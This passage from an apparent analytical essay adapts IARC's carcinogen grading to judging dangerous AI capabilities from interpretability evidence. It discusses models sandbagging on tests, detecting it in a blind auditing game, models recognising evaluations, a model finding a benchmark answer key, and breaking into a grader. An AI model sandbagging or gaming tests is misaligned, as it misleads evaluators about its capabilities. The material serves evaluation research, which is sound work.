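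Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial data from 3,200 known features, so they could count how many an autoencoder found. In the more realistic version of this test, some features were much rarer than others. Four leading autoencoder designs each accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were common ones.

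Features for a dangerous skill may well be rare in ordinary text, and an autoencoder is likely to miss rare features. If an autoencoder's list has no hacking feature, a panel shouldn't take that as evidence that the model can't hack.

The DeepMind team tested whether sparse autoencoders would help detect harmful requests in unfamiliar forms. They expected a classifier based on a few meaningful features to ignore accidental patterns in the training data. A classifier with at least five features was almost perfect on familiar data but did worse than an ordinary probe on the new forms. The team concluded that its autoencoders had not found the concepts needed for the task, and made fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

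The autoencoders' one clear success was revealing the problem with the question marks. Some of the ordinary probe's good performance therefore came from data the team had cleaned with their help. It seems sensible for a panel to use autoencoders in the same way, to get ideas for what to test and to find flaws in a dataset, but a labelled feature by itself should not rate above limited.

### Circuit tracing

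In circuit tracing, researchers look for the part of a network (the circuit) that carries out a task, and try to work out what each piece of it does. A positive result shows that the circuit can reproduce the behaviour on the inputs tested, but it doesn't rule out other explanations.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 circuits in it that each computed XOR perfectly. Each circuit had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations of what its neurons were doing.

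They also worked in the other direction, starting with two possible algorithms and looking for places in the network that behaved like each step. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in 159 ways altogether. These matches passed causal tests, in which changing a step in the algorithm had the same effect as changing the matching part of the network.

The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the hidden layers went from two neurons to five. It fell when a network had to learn several tasks at once, though only up to four tasks. Large language models learn a huge number of tasks, so they may have fewer alternative explanations. Méloux and colleagues accept that their results might not hold for such models, but say that anyone who believes they don't has to demonstrate it.

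A panel can often reach a capability verdict without choosing between several explanations. IARC doesn't require a full causal pathway before it grades a key characteristic as strong, and a panel doesn't need to know which of 85 circuits is the real one if all of them imply that the model can do the task. It should be more careful when the explanations imply different capabilities. For example, one circuit might imply that a model works out an exploit from the code, while another that fits equally well implies that it recalls a published one.

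As a control, researchers should search for other circuits of similar size that could explain the result, find inputs on which the rival explanations make different predictions, and run the whole model on those inputs. They should also remove the original circuit from the model, because a circuit that can do the task alone is not necessarily the one the model uses.

### Causal interventions

Of these methods, only causal interventions, such as suppression experiments, directly test whether a model uses a particular internal state. A positive result shows that changing that state can influence the behaviour.

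The simplest alternative explanation is general damage. Deleting part of a model may make it worse at hacking because it makes the model worse at everything. *Decodability is Not Causality* controls for this by also deleting random sets of features of the same size, and by counting a result only if the model's output was still coherent. A panel should also ask for results on related harmless tasks. The figures below are illustrative.

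| | Exploit tasks solved | Ordinary programming tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 60% | 80% |
| Flaw-to-exploit link deleted | 15% | 78% |
| Random deletion of the same size | 57% | 79% |

This would be good evidence that the model needs the link. If the deletion had also cut performance on ordinary programming to 20%, the result would show little more than that the model was broken.

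An intervention can also put the model in a state it would never enter on its own. Méloux and colleagues describe a debate over whether some interventions work by activating dormant pathways, which would give a misleading picture of what the model normally does. Copying activations from one real run to another reduces this risk, because each piece at least comes from a state the model has been in. A successful edit also doesn't prove that researchers have correctly identified the model's own concepts, since the crippled autoencoders worked as well as fully trained ones for editing behaviour.

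A suppression experiment that fails is harder to interpret. If a large model has several circuits that can do the same job, as the toy networks did, blocking one may change nothing even if the model normally uses it. The panel should treat a failed experiment as a lack of evidence for the mechanism and only weak evidence against it.

The experiment also needs a behaviour to suppress, because deleting the link can't lower the score of a model that fails every hacking test. Researchers can use easier tasks that the model passes, but then the finding applies to those tasks, and the panel still has to judge whether the mechanism would work at the threshold level.

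### The dispute over reliability

Interpretability researchers disagree about what the negative results mean. In a public discussion with another researcher, Sam Marks, Neel Nanda of the DeepMind team said that the harmful-request experiment was only one of several reasons he changed his mind. Sparse autoencoders had also failed at other practical tasks, they had many technical flaws, and most of their successes seemed niche or contrived. He argued that if they were as good as people had hoped, it shouldn't be so hard to find uses for them.

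Marks replied that the experiment didn't test whether autoencoders split a model's activations into the right concepts, and that even a perfect autoencoder might not have produced a better classifier. He thought some of the failures should lower people's opinion of interpretability in general, because simple methods that involve no understanding of the model had done just as well. He counted ordinary probes among those methods when researchers use them only to classify.

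Marks was still more hopeful about interpretability for problems where nobody can collect the right data. For example, it is hard to build a dataset that separates a model whose answers match what it represents as true from one whose answers match what it predicts people want to hear. Another participant doubted that this would matter much in practice if developers put as much effort into creating data as they would into interpretability.

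I think Marks is right that a poor classifier doesn't prove that an autoencoder has found the wrong concepts. But Korznikov and colleagues used known concepts to test whether autoencoders find the right ones, and most designs did badly. Nanda's practical standard is also closer to what a panel needs. A panel has to know whether a method gives the right answer about the model it is assessing, regardless of whether researchers call that method interpretability.

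Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detection that apply more widely. The strong hope, which they consider out of reach for current methods, is for a detector that supports confident claims about what a model believes, even when the model is uncooperative. The weak hope, which they think is still plausible, is for a detector that usefully adds to other evidence. They also found that detection of prompted lies improved as models became more capable. IARC's table mostly depends on something like the weak hope, because strong evidence of key characteristics can't by itself take an agent above Group 2B.

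### The grading table

The panel should grade a finding strong if it meets the "strong" standard in every row of the table below, inadequate if it falls into the "inadequate" column in any row, and limited otherwise. This is stricter than IARC, which doesn't require suppression experiments. The stricter rule is reasonable because AI researchers can often run these experiments in days, whereas an animal cancer study takes years, and because successful probes alone can't show that a model uses what they detect.

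The panel should separately record which model the evidence came from, as IARC records whether evidence came from humans or experimental systems. When strong evidence comes from a different model, getting the same result from one probe in the assessed model isn't enough to make it strong evidence about that model.

By these standards, a deception probe like the ones above would be at best limited evidence that a model is sandbagging. It would be inadequate evidence if its score fell to near chance on realistic examples of sandbagging.

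| Test | Strong | Limited | Inadequate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claim** | The model uses or needs the mechanism for the dangerous task | The information is present, but its use is uncertain | The claim is vague, or researchers chose it to fit the results |
| **Controls** | The result clearly beats every relevant control: arbitrary labels, text alone, a randomised model, rival circuits or random deletions | The margin is small, or one relevant control is missing | A control does equally well, or there are no controls |
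| **Range of evidence** | At least two kinds of method and two independently built datasets agree | There is only one method or one dataset | There are only a few selected examples |
| **New data** | The result holds on kinds of task that researchers did not use to find it | It holds only on similar tasks, or gets much weaker on new ones | It falls to near chance on new tasks |
| **Coherence** | The findings fit together, and researchers can explain any exceptions | Similar studies disagree for no known reason | There are serious doubts about the labels or the design |
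| **Suppression** | Blocking the mechanism sharply reduces success at the dangerous task and largely spares other skills | Nobody has tried it, or blocking also harms other skills | Blocking has no more effect than a random change |

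## When internal evidence may raise a verdict

IARC can use strong mechanistic evidence to place an agent in Group 1 even when studies of cancer in people are inconclusive. It has done this for a gas that hospitals use to sterilise equipment, the most potent dioxin, and a chemical used to make non-stick coatings. For all three, the evidence of cancer was sufficient in animals but only limited in people.

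| Agent | Raised to Group 1 | Earlier group | Cancers with limited evidence in people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethylene oxide | 1994 | 2A | Cancers of the blood and lymphatic system |
| TCDD, a dioxin | 1997 | 2B | All cancers combined |
| PFOA | 2023 | 2B | Kidney and testicular cancer |

### Ethylene oxide

The human studies in IARC's *Ethylene Oxide* (1994) found a small excess of cancers of the blood and lymphatic system. In the largest study of people who sterilised equipment, deaths from these cancers were only slightly higher than expected, but they rose with cumulative exposure. The estimated rate was 1.2 times normal for someone exposed to one part per million throughout a 45-year working life. IARC gave less weight to studies of chemical workers because they also handled other chemicals. It had already graded the human evidence limited in 1987, when it put ethylene oxide in Group 2A.

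The stronger evidence came from workers' blood cells. Researchers found structural damage to chromosomes in 11 of 14 studies and more exchanges of material between the two copies of a chromosome in 20 of 23, but a test for micronuclei was positive in only three of eight. The damage generally increased with the level and duration of exposure, and in one study it was still there two years after exposure ended. The gas had also bound to the workers' haemoglobin in proportion to the dose.

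Rodents showed the same early effects and then developed tumours, including leukaemia in rats and lymphomas in mice. Ethylene oxide reacts directly with DNA and proteins, so there was little reason to think this chemistry would be harmless in people. The workers had the early damage, and their small excess of cancer was similar in kind to some of the animal tumours. This made chance or another chemical a less convincing explanation for the excess.

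### TCDD

TCDD is an unwanted by-product of making certain herbicides. According to IARC's *Polychlorinated Dibenzo-para-Dioxins* (1997), the most heavily exposed workers had about 1.4 times the expected rate of cancer overall. The Working Group was cautious because very few agents increase cancer at many sites in the body without any one site standing out.

TCDD doesn't seem to damage DNA directly, and studies of exposed people had found no clear chromosome damage. TCDD acts through the Ah receptor, a protein that switches genes on and off. In mice, the dioxins that bound most tightly to this receptor were the most potent at causing skin tumours, and mice with a less sensitive form of the receptor needed higher doses. The receptor works the same way in humans, and human cells responded to TCDD much as rodent cells did.

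The Working Group also compared doses in workers and rats. Three groups of heavily exposed workers had averaged about 1,000 to 2,000 nanograms of TCDD per kilogram of blood fat, with some individuals far higher. Rats that developed liver and lung cancers had 5,000 to 10,000. IARC described the levels as similar, but the typical worker was closer to a second group of rats, at 1,500 to 2,000, which developed only abnormal growths in the liver and lungs.

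This upgrade was harder to agree on. *Dioxin Revisited* (Steenland, Bertazzi and colleagues, 2004) reports that the group divided mainly over how to use the mechanistic data. Later evidence supported the decision. Among Dutch workers, those with medium or high exposure had four to five times the cancer mortality of colleagues with low exposure. Researchers also found that the Ah receptor system was still altered in residents of Seveso, Italy, nearly 20 years after an industrial accident exposed them to TCDD. IARC has since graded the human cancer evidence as sufficient.

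The human evidence on ethylene oxide has not strengthened in the same way. *Identifying occupational carcinogens*, which covers IARC's evaluations up to 2017, still lists it among the agents placed in Group 1 on mechanistic evidence.

### PFOA and PFOS

*Carcinogenicity of perfluorooctanoic acid and perfluorooctanesulfonic acid* notes that PFOA had been in Group 2B since 2014. A Working Group re-evaluated it in November 2023, together with PFOS, a related chemical once common in firefighting foam. IARC's *Perfluorooctanoic Acid (PFOA) and Perfluorooctanesulfonic Acid (PFOS)* (2025) gives the reasoning.

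People with more PFOA in their blood had more infections and responded less well to vaccines. They also had changes in small RNA molecules linked to cancer and in the chemical tags on their DNA, and some of the DNA changes persisted from birth to adolescence. The Working Group took this as strong evidence in exposed humans that PFOA suppresses the immune system and causes epigenetic alterations. In one well-conducted study, PFOA also caused tumours in rats of both sexes. The human and animal evidence together put PFOA in Group 1.

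The connection between mechanism and tumours is looser for PFOA than for the other two agents. The rats' tumours were in the liver, pancreas and uterus, and IARC doesn't trace them to weaker immunity or altered DNA tags in its rationale, though the 2019 rules don't require it to. PFOA also lacked strong evidence of genotoxicity, which all nine of the upgraded agents in Rusyn and Wright's analysis had. A commentary, *Understanding IARC's PFOA and PFOS carcinogenicity assessments* (2024), argues that the Working Group overstated the evidence on both chemicals and that the associations in people were weak and inconsistent.

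PFOS had strong evidence of the same two characteristics in exposed people, but IARC placed it only in Group 2B because the animal evidence was limited. PFOS caused a mixture of benign and malignant tumours in female rats, but in males IARC reports an increase only in benign liver tumours. If the males had developed the same mixture, the table would have allowed Group 1.

### How often mechanism leads to Group 1

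These upgrades are uncommon. *Progress in identifying the preventable causes of human cancer* (Schubauer-Berigan, Madia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the 24 agents that had entered Group 1 since IARC re-evaluated the whole group more than 15 years ago. Twenty-two had sufficient evidence of cancer in humans, and the exceptions were PFOA and the dioxin-like PCBs, a set of industrial chemicals. The older record is similar. *Identifying occupational carcinogens* found that seven of the 70 Group 1 agents to which people are exposed at work had reached the group on mechanistic evidence.

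Mechanistic evidence more often moves an agent between the lower groups, as it did for the flame retardant TCPP. A panel on AI should likewise expect internal evidence to raise a verdict from "possibly" to "probably" more often than it establishes that a model has a capability.

### Facts that a model knows but doesn't say

Internal evidence can raise a capability verdict only if a model's internals sometimes reveal more than its behaviour does. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested whether this happens with simple facts. They asked three small open models about 1,700 questions, such as who wrote a book or which company made a product, and sampled 1,000 answers to each question.

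They defined knowledge as the ability to rank correct answers above wrong ones. The score for each question is the share of correct-wrong answer pairs in which the correct answer ranks higher. If a question has one correct answer and four wrong ones, a method that ranks the correct answer above three of the wrong ones scores 0.75, and a method that ranks it above all four scores 1.

Gekhman and colleagues then compared two ways of ranking answers. The external methods used only the probabilities the model gave to words, such as the probability of an answer or of calling that answer true. The internal method used a probe trained to predict from the model's activations whether an answer was correct. The probe ranked answers better than every external method in all three models. The relative gap averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Meta's Llama to 57% for Google's Gemma.

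For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong, so the researchers added the correct one by hand. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it.

This may not count as a capability, because someone who asks the model the question will almost never get the answer, though someone with a list of candidate answers and access to the activations might. The comparison also favours the probe somewhat, because it was trained on about 2,000 labelled questions and the external methods weren't. By the grading table in the previous section, the result would be limited evidence, since it shows that the information is present but not that the model can use it. Recalling an author's name is also very different from carrying out an attack with many steps.

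Gekhman and colleagues also used the probe to choose among the 1,000 sampled answers, which raised accuracy by 12% in relative terms over the model's default answer. That gain is behavioural evidence about the model and probe as a combined system. Anyone with the weights could build such a system, so the gain would matter for a model with public weights.

### A blind test of sandbagging detection

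The harder case is a model that can produce the right answer but holds back, which is called sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this could be detected. The UK's AI Security Institute ran the study with researchers from FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests. The other three were benign but could have odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team had to find the sandbagging models without being told how many there were. The organisers could check the answers because each sandbagging model scored at least 10 percentage points higher under a condition that the second team didn't know.

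In the first phase, the second team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, vary the prompts and use probes for deception. They classified one of the five models correctly, missing one of the sandbagging models and wrongly labeling all three benign ones as sandbagging. In the second phase, they had 80 more hours and could also train the models. They found the sandbagging model they had missed, but still got only two of the five right. Someone who tossed a coin for each model would get two or fewer right half the time.

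| Method | Result on sandbagging models | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts and varying prompts | Missed one | Benign models looked suspicious |
| Deception probes | Correctly signalled one, across many tasks | False alarms caused by harmless habits |
| Training on one correct answer from the same test | Restored full performance in both | Sometimes improved benign models too |
| Training on answers from other tests | Ineffective | A model may sandbag on one test only |
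| Sparse autoencoders, sandbagging probes and fuzzing | Promising | The teams tried them only after the game |

The probes did better than the methods that used only text. But the second team had trouble calibrating and checking the probes, so it couldn't tell the correct signal from the false ones. A panel in that position would have had no good reason to trust the probe on the one model where it was right. The game also can't be used to estimate a detection rate reliably, because it had only two sandbagging models, both built from the same Llama model.

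Fuzzing is one of a family of methods that randomly disturb a model's internals. Tice and colleagues (2024, cited in Taylor and colleagues) tried to detect sandbagging by adding noise to the weights. Noise normally makes a model worse, so if a score goes up, the noise has probably disrupted something that was keeping it down. The method is attractive to a panel because its result is a better test score, which is easier to interpret than a number from a probe.

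A sandbagging signal suggests that a model can do better than it did, but doesn't show whether the model would reach the threshold. If the signal is reliable, the panel has reason to discount the failed tests. But to raise the verdict, it needs evidence of the dangerous skill itself, such as the link from flaw to exploit.

### Conditions for a raise

The upgrades to Group 1 had more behind them than a suggestive mechanism. The agents clearly caused cancer in animals, and there was evidence that people were subject to the same kind of effect. A panel on AI could reasonably ask for three things before it raises a verdict:

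- researchers have found strong internal evidence of the dangerous skill in the assessed model itself;
- the model's behaviour gives some support, either limited direct evidence or sufficient proxy evidence;
- a causal test connects the mechanism to tasks near the threshold.

The first condition is stricter than IARC's table, under which strong evidence from experimental systems can sometimes raise an agent's classification. Toxicologists often can't run the experiment they want on people, but a developer can nearly always examine its own model. A finding from a different model should therefore prompt that examination instead of replacing it.

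The second condition is also stricter than IARC's rule, because it doesn't allow key characteristics alone to raise a verdict to Group 2B. IARC drew its list from known carcinogens, but nobody has tested the list proposed for hacking. Until researchers have checked that list on reference models, markers without any supporting behaviour should lead to more tests and leave the verdict at "not classifiable". A model descended from one over the threshold is different, because the parent's behaviour already provides support.

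A suppression experiment on easier tasks only begins to meet the third condition. The comparison of TCDD levels in workers and rats suggests how to extend the experiment to the threshold. Researchers could measure how active the flaw-to-exploit link is when the model solves hard benchmark tasks, block the link there to confirm that the score falls, and then check whether the link is about as active when the model works on a realistic network. If the link is active only on textbook examples, the verdict should not be raised.

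The table below shows the verdicts that would follow, using the names of IARC's groups. It assumes that the causal test has succeeded.

| Behavioural evidence | No strong internal evidence | Strong, on isolated inputs | Strong, during a realistic task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct limited, proxy sufficient | 2A | 2A | 1 |
| Direct limited, proxy less than sufficient | 2B | 2A | 2A |
| Direct inadequate, proxy sufficient | 2B | 2A | 1 |
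| Direct inadequate, proxy less than sufficient | 3 | 3 | 3 |

If the direct evidence suggests that the capability is absent, internal evidence shouldn't raise the verdict. Giving the direct evidence that grade requires strong elicitation and a check for sandbagging, so a conflicting internal finding is a reason to recheck the grade.

The two entries for Group 1 need particular caution. Cancer can take decades to develop, so researchers may find chromosome damage in workers long before anyone could count enough tumours. But when researchers record an AI model's activations during a realistic attack, they normally find out the same day whether the attack worked. If it failed despite strong internal evidence, that needs explaining. The model may have held back, or it may have most of the skill but fail at a step that the researchers didn't examine. IARC's rules make this route to Group 1 optional,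 and a panel on AI should use it sparingly. It is easiest to justify for a task that testers have to stop before the harmful step, as they might with a biological weapon.

Requiring behavioural support has a serious drawback. A model that sandbags on every test would provide none, so the rule could block a raise exactly when internal evidence matters most. But dropping the requirement would leave the panel relying on detectors that falsely flagged all three benign models tested. Under the rule, a model that sandbagged on every test would be judged "not classifiable", which doesn't clear it. If the model is holding back, a causal test may also bring out the missing behaviour.

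### When the test produces new behaviour

Blocking a mechanism can show that a model depends on it. Researchers can also try to remove whatever is lowering the model's performance, for example by suppressing its internal representation of being tested. Abdelnabi and Salem's steering experiments changed how safely models behaved, and testers could use the same approach with a hacking test. If the score rises, the panel should grade that as a new behavioural result.

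In a hypothetical example, a model fails at a realistic network attack in all ten attempts, but there are signs that it recognised the test. It does well on two independently built benchmarks.

| Stage | Direct evidence | Proxy evidence | Internal evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary testing | Inadequate: 0 of 10 attacks succeed | Sufficient | None | 2B |
| Researchers find and test a flaw-to-exploit link | Inadequate | Sufficient | Strong, on isolated inputs | 2A |
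| Researchers suppress the representation of being tested and repeat the attacks | Sufficient: 4 of 10 succeed | Sufficient | Strong, but no longer needed | 1 |

The four successes settle the capability verdict if the panel can rule out luck, cheating and outside help, even if nobody understands why the suppression worked. An intervention that lowers performance may only have damaged the model, but damage is very unlikely to produce a working attack on a well-defended network.

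Comparing the two sets of ten attacks helps answer a separate question, whether the model had been sandbagging. If the suppression made no difference and four of the 20 attacks were going to succeed anyway, all four would fall in the second set about 4% of the time. Researchers should also try random changes of the same size. If the model also shows the ability after those changes, the representation of being tested may not have been the reason it didn't show it before.

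Once the panel has counted the four attacks' success in the direct stream, it can't count it again as the behavioural support for an internal finding. The panel should state in its written verdict that testers had to alter the model's activations. Most users of a hosted model can't do that, which lowers the risk from the product but doesn't change the capability verdict.

### Can training add the capability it seems to reveal?

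Further training is the most effective way so far to bring out hidden performance, but training also gives models new abilities. If a model passes a test after further training, the testers may have taught it the ability rather than revealed one it already had.

The auditing game gives some support to both sides. Training on a single correct answer restored the sandbagging models' full performance. One worked example can't contain everything a model needs to answer the rest of a benchmark, so most of the ability must have been there already. However, the same training sometimes improved benign models that weren't sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues therefore treat removing sandbagging and detecting it as different problems, and recommend this kind of training for removal.

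Those improvements were false alarms about sandbagging, but they may still have reflected real capability. A benign model might improve because the example showed it how to lay out an answer or how long to reason. In that case the earlier test underestimated the model, and the higher score is the better measure. A capability panel can often accept the new score without deciding whether the model had been sandbagging.

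The amount of training matters more. A model could learn a good deal about hacking from a thousand worked exploits. The trained copy's successes would then be direct evidence about the copy, but only proxy evidence about the original. The panel should therefore set a limit on the number of training examples before testing begins. The second team in the game could use up to sixteen. The limit could be higher for a model with public weights, or one that customers can train further, if the threshold covers what its users could do with it.

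To check whether examples taught a model a capability or revealed one it already had, researchers can give the same examples to a reference model known to lack the capability. Suppose one example raises the assessed model's score from 20% to 70% and the reference model's from 20% to 25%. The example taught very little, so most of the assessed model's gain must come from something it already had. If both models reach 70%, either the example taught them something useful or the original test was badly set up. Researchers should also look at how the score rises, because a jump after one example suggests a hidden ability, while a slow climb over hundreds looks more like learning. The final test must use tasks different enough from the examples that the model can't copy a solution.

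Training also has practical limits. The examples in the auditing game came from Claude Opus 4.1, a stronger model than the ones under test. When the assessed model is the most capable in the world, there may be no stronger model to supply correct answers, and for some dangerous tasks nobody should write them. Examples from other, safer tests would be easier to get, but they didn't work in the game. Models that sandbag in pursuit of their own goals may also resist training in a way that the game's models didn't. In these cases, a panel may have to decide on proxy tests and internal evidence alone. Under the conditions above, that evidence would usually raise the verdict from "possibly" to "probably" capable.

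## When internal evidence may lower a verdict

A developer may also want to use internal evidence to argue that its model is less capable than the tests suggest. IARC lets mechanistic evidence lower a classification only when there is strong evidence that the mechanism causing tumours in animals does not operate in humans.

IARC refers Working Groups to published criteria for judging this, which cover certain tumours of the thyroid, kidney, bladder and other organs. Working Groups apply the discount one tumour site at a time, and typically don't apply it when there is strong evidence of key characteristics.

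Failing to find a mechanism does not lower a classification. When the available mechanistic results are negative, IARC grades the evidence "inadequate", as it does when there are no data. Suppose a chemical causes tumours in rats and mice, and dozens of tests find no sign that it damages DNA. The chemical stays in Group 2B, because it may cause cancer in another way, as TCDD does.

The one formal use of negative results is to support a sentence describing an agent as well studied and without evidence of carcinogenic activity. A Working Group may add this sentence if studies of both people and animals suggest that the agent doesn't cause cancer. If only the animal studies suggest this, the group also needs strong negative mechanistic evidence from tests relevant to human cancer. Negative mechanistic evidence alone is never enough, and the agent stays in Group 3 with or without the sentence.

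### Saccharin

IARC discounted animal tumours when it evaluated the sweetener saccharin in 1998. *Saccharin and its salts* (1999) reports that sodium saccharin caused bladder tumours in male rats in six studies, so IARC graded the animal evidence "sufficient". It graded the human evidence "inadequate". An early Canadian study had linked sweeteners to bladder cancer in men, but later studies, including one of several thousand people, did not confirm the link. These grades would normally have led to Group 2B.

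High doses of sodium saccharin cause a precipitate containing calcium phosphate to form in rat urine. The precipitate damages the lining of the bladder, the surviving cells multiply to repair it, and tumours can follow. The process seems to require urine with a pH of at least 6.5, a lot of calcium phosphate and protein, and a high concentration of dissolved substances. Only rats appear to have that combination. The Working Group concluded that the mechanism was not relevant to humans and placed saccharin in Group 3.

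Several comparisons supported this explanation. High doses of other sodium salts produced the same precipitate. The acid form of saccharin puts about as much saccharin into the urine as sodium saccharin does, but it didn't damage rats' bladders. Doses of sodium saccharin that made bladder cells multiply in rats did not do so in mice, hamsters or guinea pigs. The bladder was the only organ affected, so the group had no other tumours to explain. A few positive tests for genetic damage remained puzzling, but saccharin is still in Group 3.

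### DEHP

IARC made a similar decision on di(2-ethylhexyl) phthalate (DEHP), a chemical that makes plastics flexible, but later reversed it. DEHP was in Group 2B until a Working Group met in Lyon in February 2000. edie's *phthalate declassified as carcinogen but reproductive worries remain* reports that the Working Group moved it to "not classifiable" because the mechanism behind its liver tumours in rats and mice was not relevant to humans.

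In rodents, DEHP makes liver cells produce more peroxisomes, small structures that help break down fats. Researchers had not documented this response in human liver cells or in the livers of exposed monkeys and other primates. According to IARC's *Some Industrial Chemicals*, the group applied recently established criteria for chemicals that cause this response and found DEHP and two others not classifiable.

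In 2011 another Working Group put DEHP back in Group 2B. *Mechanistic considerations for human relevance of cancer hazard of di(2-ethylhexyl) phthalate* gives the reasons. The peroxisome response depends on a receptor called PPARα, which plays an important part in rats and mice. But newer studies of animals and exposed people suggested that several molecular pathways, in several types of liver cell, contributed to the tumours. DEHP also had toxic and carcinogenic effects outside the liver. So the group could no longer rule out that the rodent findings were relevant to humans.

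By then there was also more evidence about DNA damage. IARC describes a study in which men with more of a DEHP breakdown product in their urine had more DNA damage in their sperm, although an earlier study with fewer samples had found no such relationship. DEHP was still negative in most tests on bacteria, but other tests for DNA damage gave robust positive results.

So the mechanistic argument failed because it was incomplete. In *The Science and Practice of Carcinogen Identification and Evaluation*, Cogliano, Baan and colleagues (2004) had already warned that evidence linking tumours to one mechanism can't by itself rule out others. One mechanism may also have more support than its rivals only because researchers spent more money studying it.

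A more recent verdict suggests this discount has become harder to get. In June 2026 IARC counted the liver tumours that diisononyl phthalate, a chemical related to DEHP, caused in rats and mice, along with kidney tumours in male rats. The evidence was strong for only one key characteristic of carcinogens, interference with receptors. In 2000 DEHP's effect on a receptor was part of the case for discounting its tumours, but under the current rules evidence of that general kind can count towards a hazard instead.

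### Atrazine

IARC's *Atrazine* reports that the weedkiller increased mammary tumours in female Sprague-Dawley rats in four studies. The 1998 Working Group judged the animal evidence sufficient but discounted it.

In Sprague-Dawley rats, atrazine disrupts the hormone signals that trigger ovulation. Their reproductive systems age early and their oestrogen stays high, which encourages mammary tumours, whereas women's oestrogen falls at menopause. Atrazine did not cause mammary tumours in mice, in Fischer rats, or in Sprague-Dawley rats without ovaries. Removing the ovaries was a good suppression experiment because it blocked the proposed mechanism and the tumours didn't appear. The working group found strong evidence that the mechanism was not relevant to humans and placed atrazine in Group 3.

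In November 2025 a new Working Group placed atrazine in Group 2A, "probably carcinogenic". IARC (2025) reports that there was now limited evidence of cancer in people, for a form of non-Hodgkin lymphoma in which part of chromosome 14 has moved to chromosome 18. Two studies, from 2001 and 2006, had linked this form to atrazine or closely related weedkillers. Cattley, De Roos and colleagues (2025), in *Carcinogenicity of atrazine, alachlor, and vinclozolin*, give a combined odds ratio of 2.03, with a 95% interval of 1.12 to 3.68. The studies found no increase in lymphomas without the chromosome change. Faulty memory was an unlikely explanation, because patients wouldn't have known which form they had when they described their pesticide use, but the group could not rule out chance.

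Atrazine qualified for Group 2A in two ways. The limited human evidence was enough when combined with the animal tumours, and also when combined with strong evidence of five key characteristics in experimental systems. The second combination doesn't use the animal tumours, so the new evidence would put atrazine in Group 2A even if the 1998 group's mechanistic argument about the rats was right.

The 2025 group's view of that argument is less clear. Cattley and colleagues count the mammary tumours towards sufficient evidence and don't discuss the earlier finding. They also count uterine tumours in Fischer rats, which the 1998 group knew about but didn't count. These tumours appeared in 6 of 45 untreated rats, 8 of 52 on the low dose and 13 of 45 on the high dose. The increase was significant in one statistical test but not in another that allowed for treated rats living longer. A 2007 expert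 review published by FAO, the UN's food agency, also found the results hard to interpret because of the longer survival.

The 1998 group relied partly on atrazine having no oestrogenic activity of its own, a premise that now looks weaker. The 2025 group found that atrazine increases the activity of an enzyme that makes oestrogen and affects an oestrogen receptor in human breast cancer cells. The full Monograph, which IARC planned for late 2026 or early 2027, may explain how the 2025 group weighed this against the older work.

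The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) disputes IARC's new verdict. The New Lede's *EPA dismisses new cancer warning on atrazine, echoing Syngenta criticisms* (2025) reports that the EPA's earlier assessments found no support for linking atrazine to human cancer. The two agencies' positions were once reversed. *Should Atrazine and Related Chlorotriazines Be Considered Carcinogenic* reports that in 1999, soon after IARC had discounted the rat tumours, the EPA proposed calling atrazine a likely human carcinogen because of those tumours.

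### Why the saccharin decision lasted

| Agent | Tumours discounted | Verdict then | Verdict now | Why it changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saccharin | Bladder, in rats | 3 (1998) | 3 | It has not changed |
| DEHP | Liver, in rats and mice | 3 (2000) | 2B (2011) | The mechanism was only part of the explanation |
| Atrazine | Mammary, in one strain of rat | 3 (1998) | 2A (2025) | New evidence in people and of key characteristics |

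Three cases are too few to estimate how often such decisions fail, but they differ in useful ways. For saccharin, researchers had identified the conditions the mechanism needed and had shown that other species lacked them. For DEHP, the argument relied heavily on nobody having seen the response in human cells. The atrazine argument may have been right about mammary tumours, but it had no bearing on whether atrazine causes lymphoma in people.

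### Memorised answers and other shortcuts

The AI counterpart of a tumour that can't occur in humans is a success that couldn't occur outside the test. If a benchmark's questions and answers were in the model's training data, the model may recall an answer instead of working it out. It may also find the answer key, as Claude Opus 4.6 did on BrowseComp. A panel should discount a success only if it has strong evidence that such a shortcut produced the success and would fail on the real task.

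Whether a shortcut fails on the real task depends on the capability threshold. A model that recalls a published exploit hasn't met a threshold for finding previously unknown flaws in software. But if the threshold is helping someone make a biological weapon, a model that has memorised a working protocol is dangerous because it has memorised it. A model that passes a hacking test by breaking into the computer that grades the test has cheated, but it has also shown some ability to hack.

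The simplest check for memorisation is to write new tasks of similar difficulty and see whether the score drops. If it does, internal evidence can help explain why. For example, researchers could look for the mechanism that a model uses to recite familiar texts, such as software licences, then block it and run the hacking tasks again. The figures below are illustrative.

| | Published tasks solved | New tasks solved |
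|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 70% | 30% |
| Recall mechanism blocked | 33% | 29% |
| Random deletion of the same size | 68% | 29% |

Suppose blocking recall removes nearly all of the model's advantage on published tasks and barely affects its performance on new ones. This would be good evidence that most of the advantage came from memory, and the panel could discount the 70%. But the model still solves about 30% of tasks it has never seen. If the panel had decided in advance that 25% would indicate the capability, the result on the new tasks would still count as a success.

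In this example, the panel would have learned most of what it needed from the new tasks. The experiment on the model's internals is more valuable when writing new tasks would be slow or dangerous. Researchers would then have only the published tasks, so they should also check that blocking recall leaves ordinary programming skill intact.

Signs that a model recognises a task are much weaker evidence. A student who has seen an exam question before may still be able to solve it from scratch, and a model might too. Lowering the verdict because of recognition alone would repeat the DEHP mistake of assuming that one working mechanism excludes a second. If researchers block recall and the score stays at 68%, the panel shouldn't discount it, even if the model's activations show that the tasks are familiar.

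IARC restricts discounting when there is strong evidence of key characteristics, and that restriction makes sense here for the same reason. If researchers find that the flaw-to-exploit link is active while the model solves the published tasks, the model may be working out the exploits as well as remembering them. The panel should then keep the original grade until the model has attempted new tasks.

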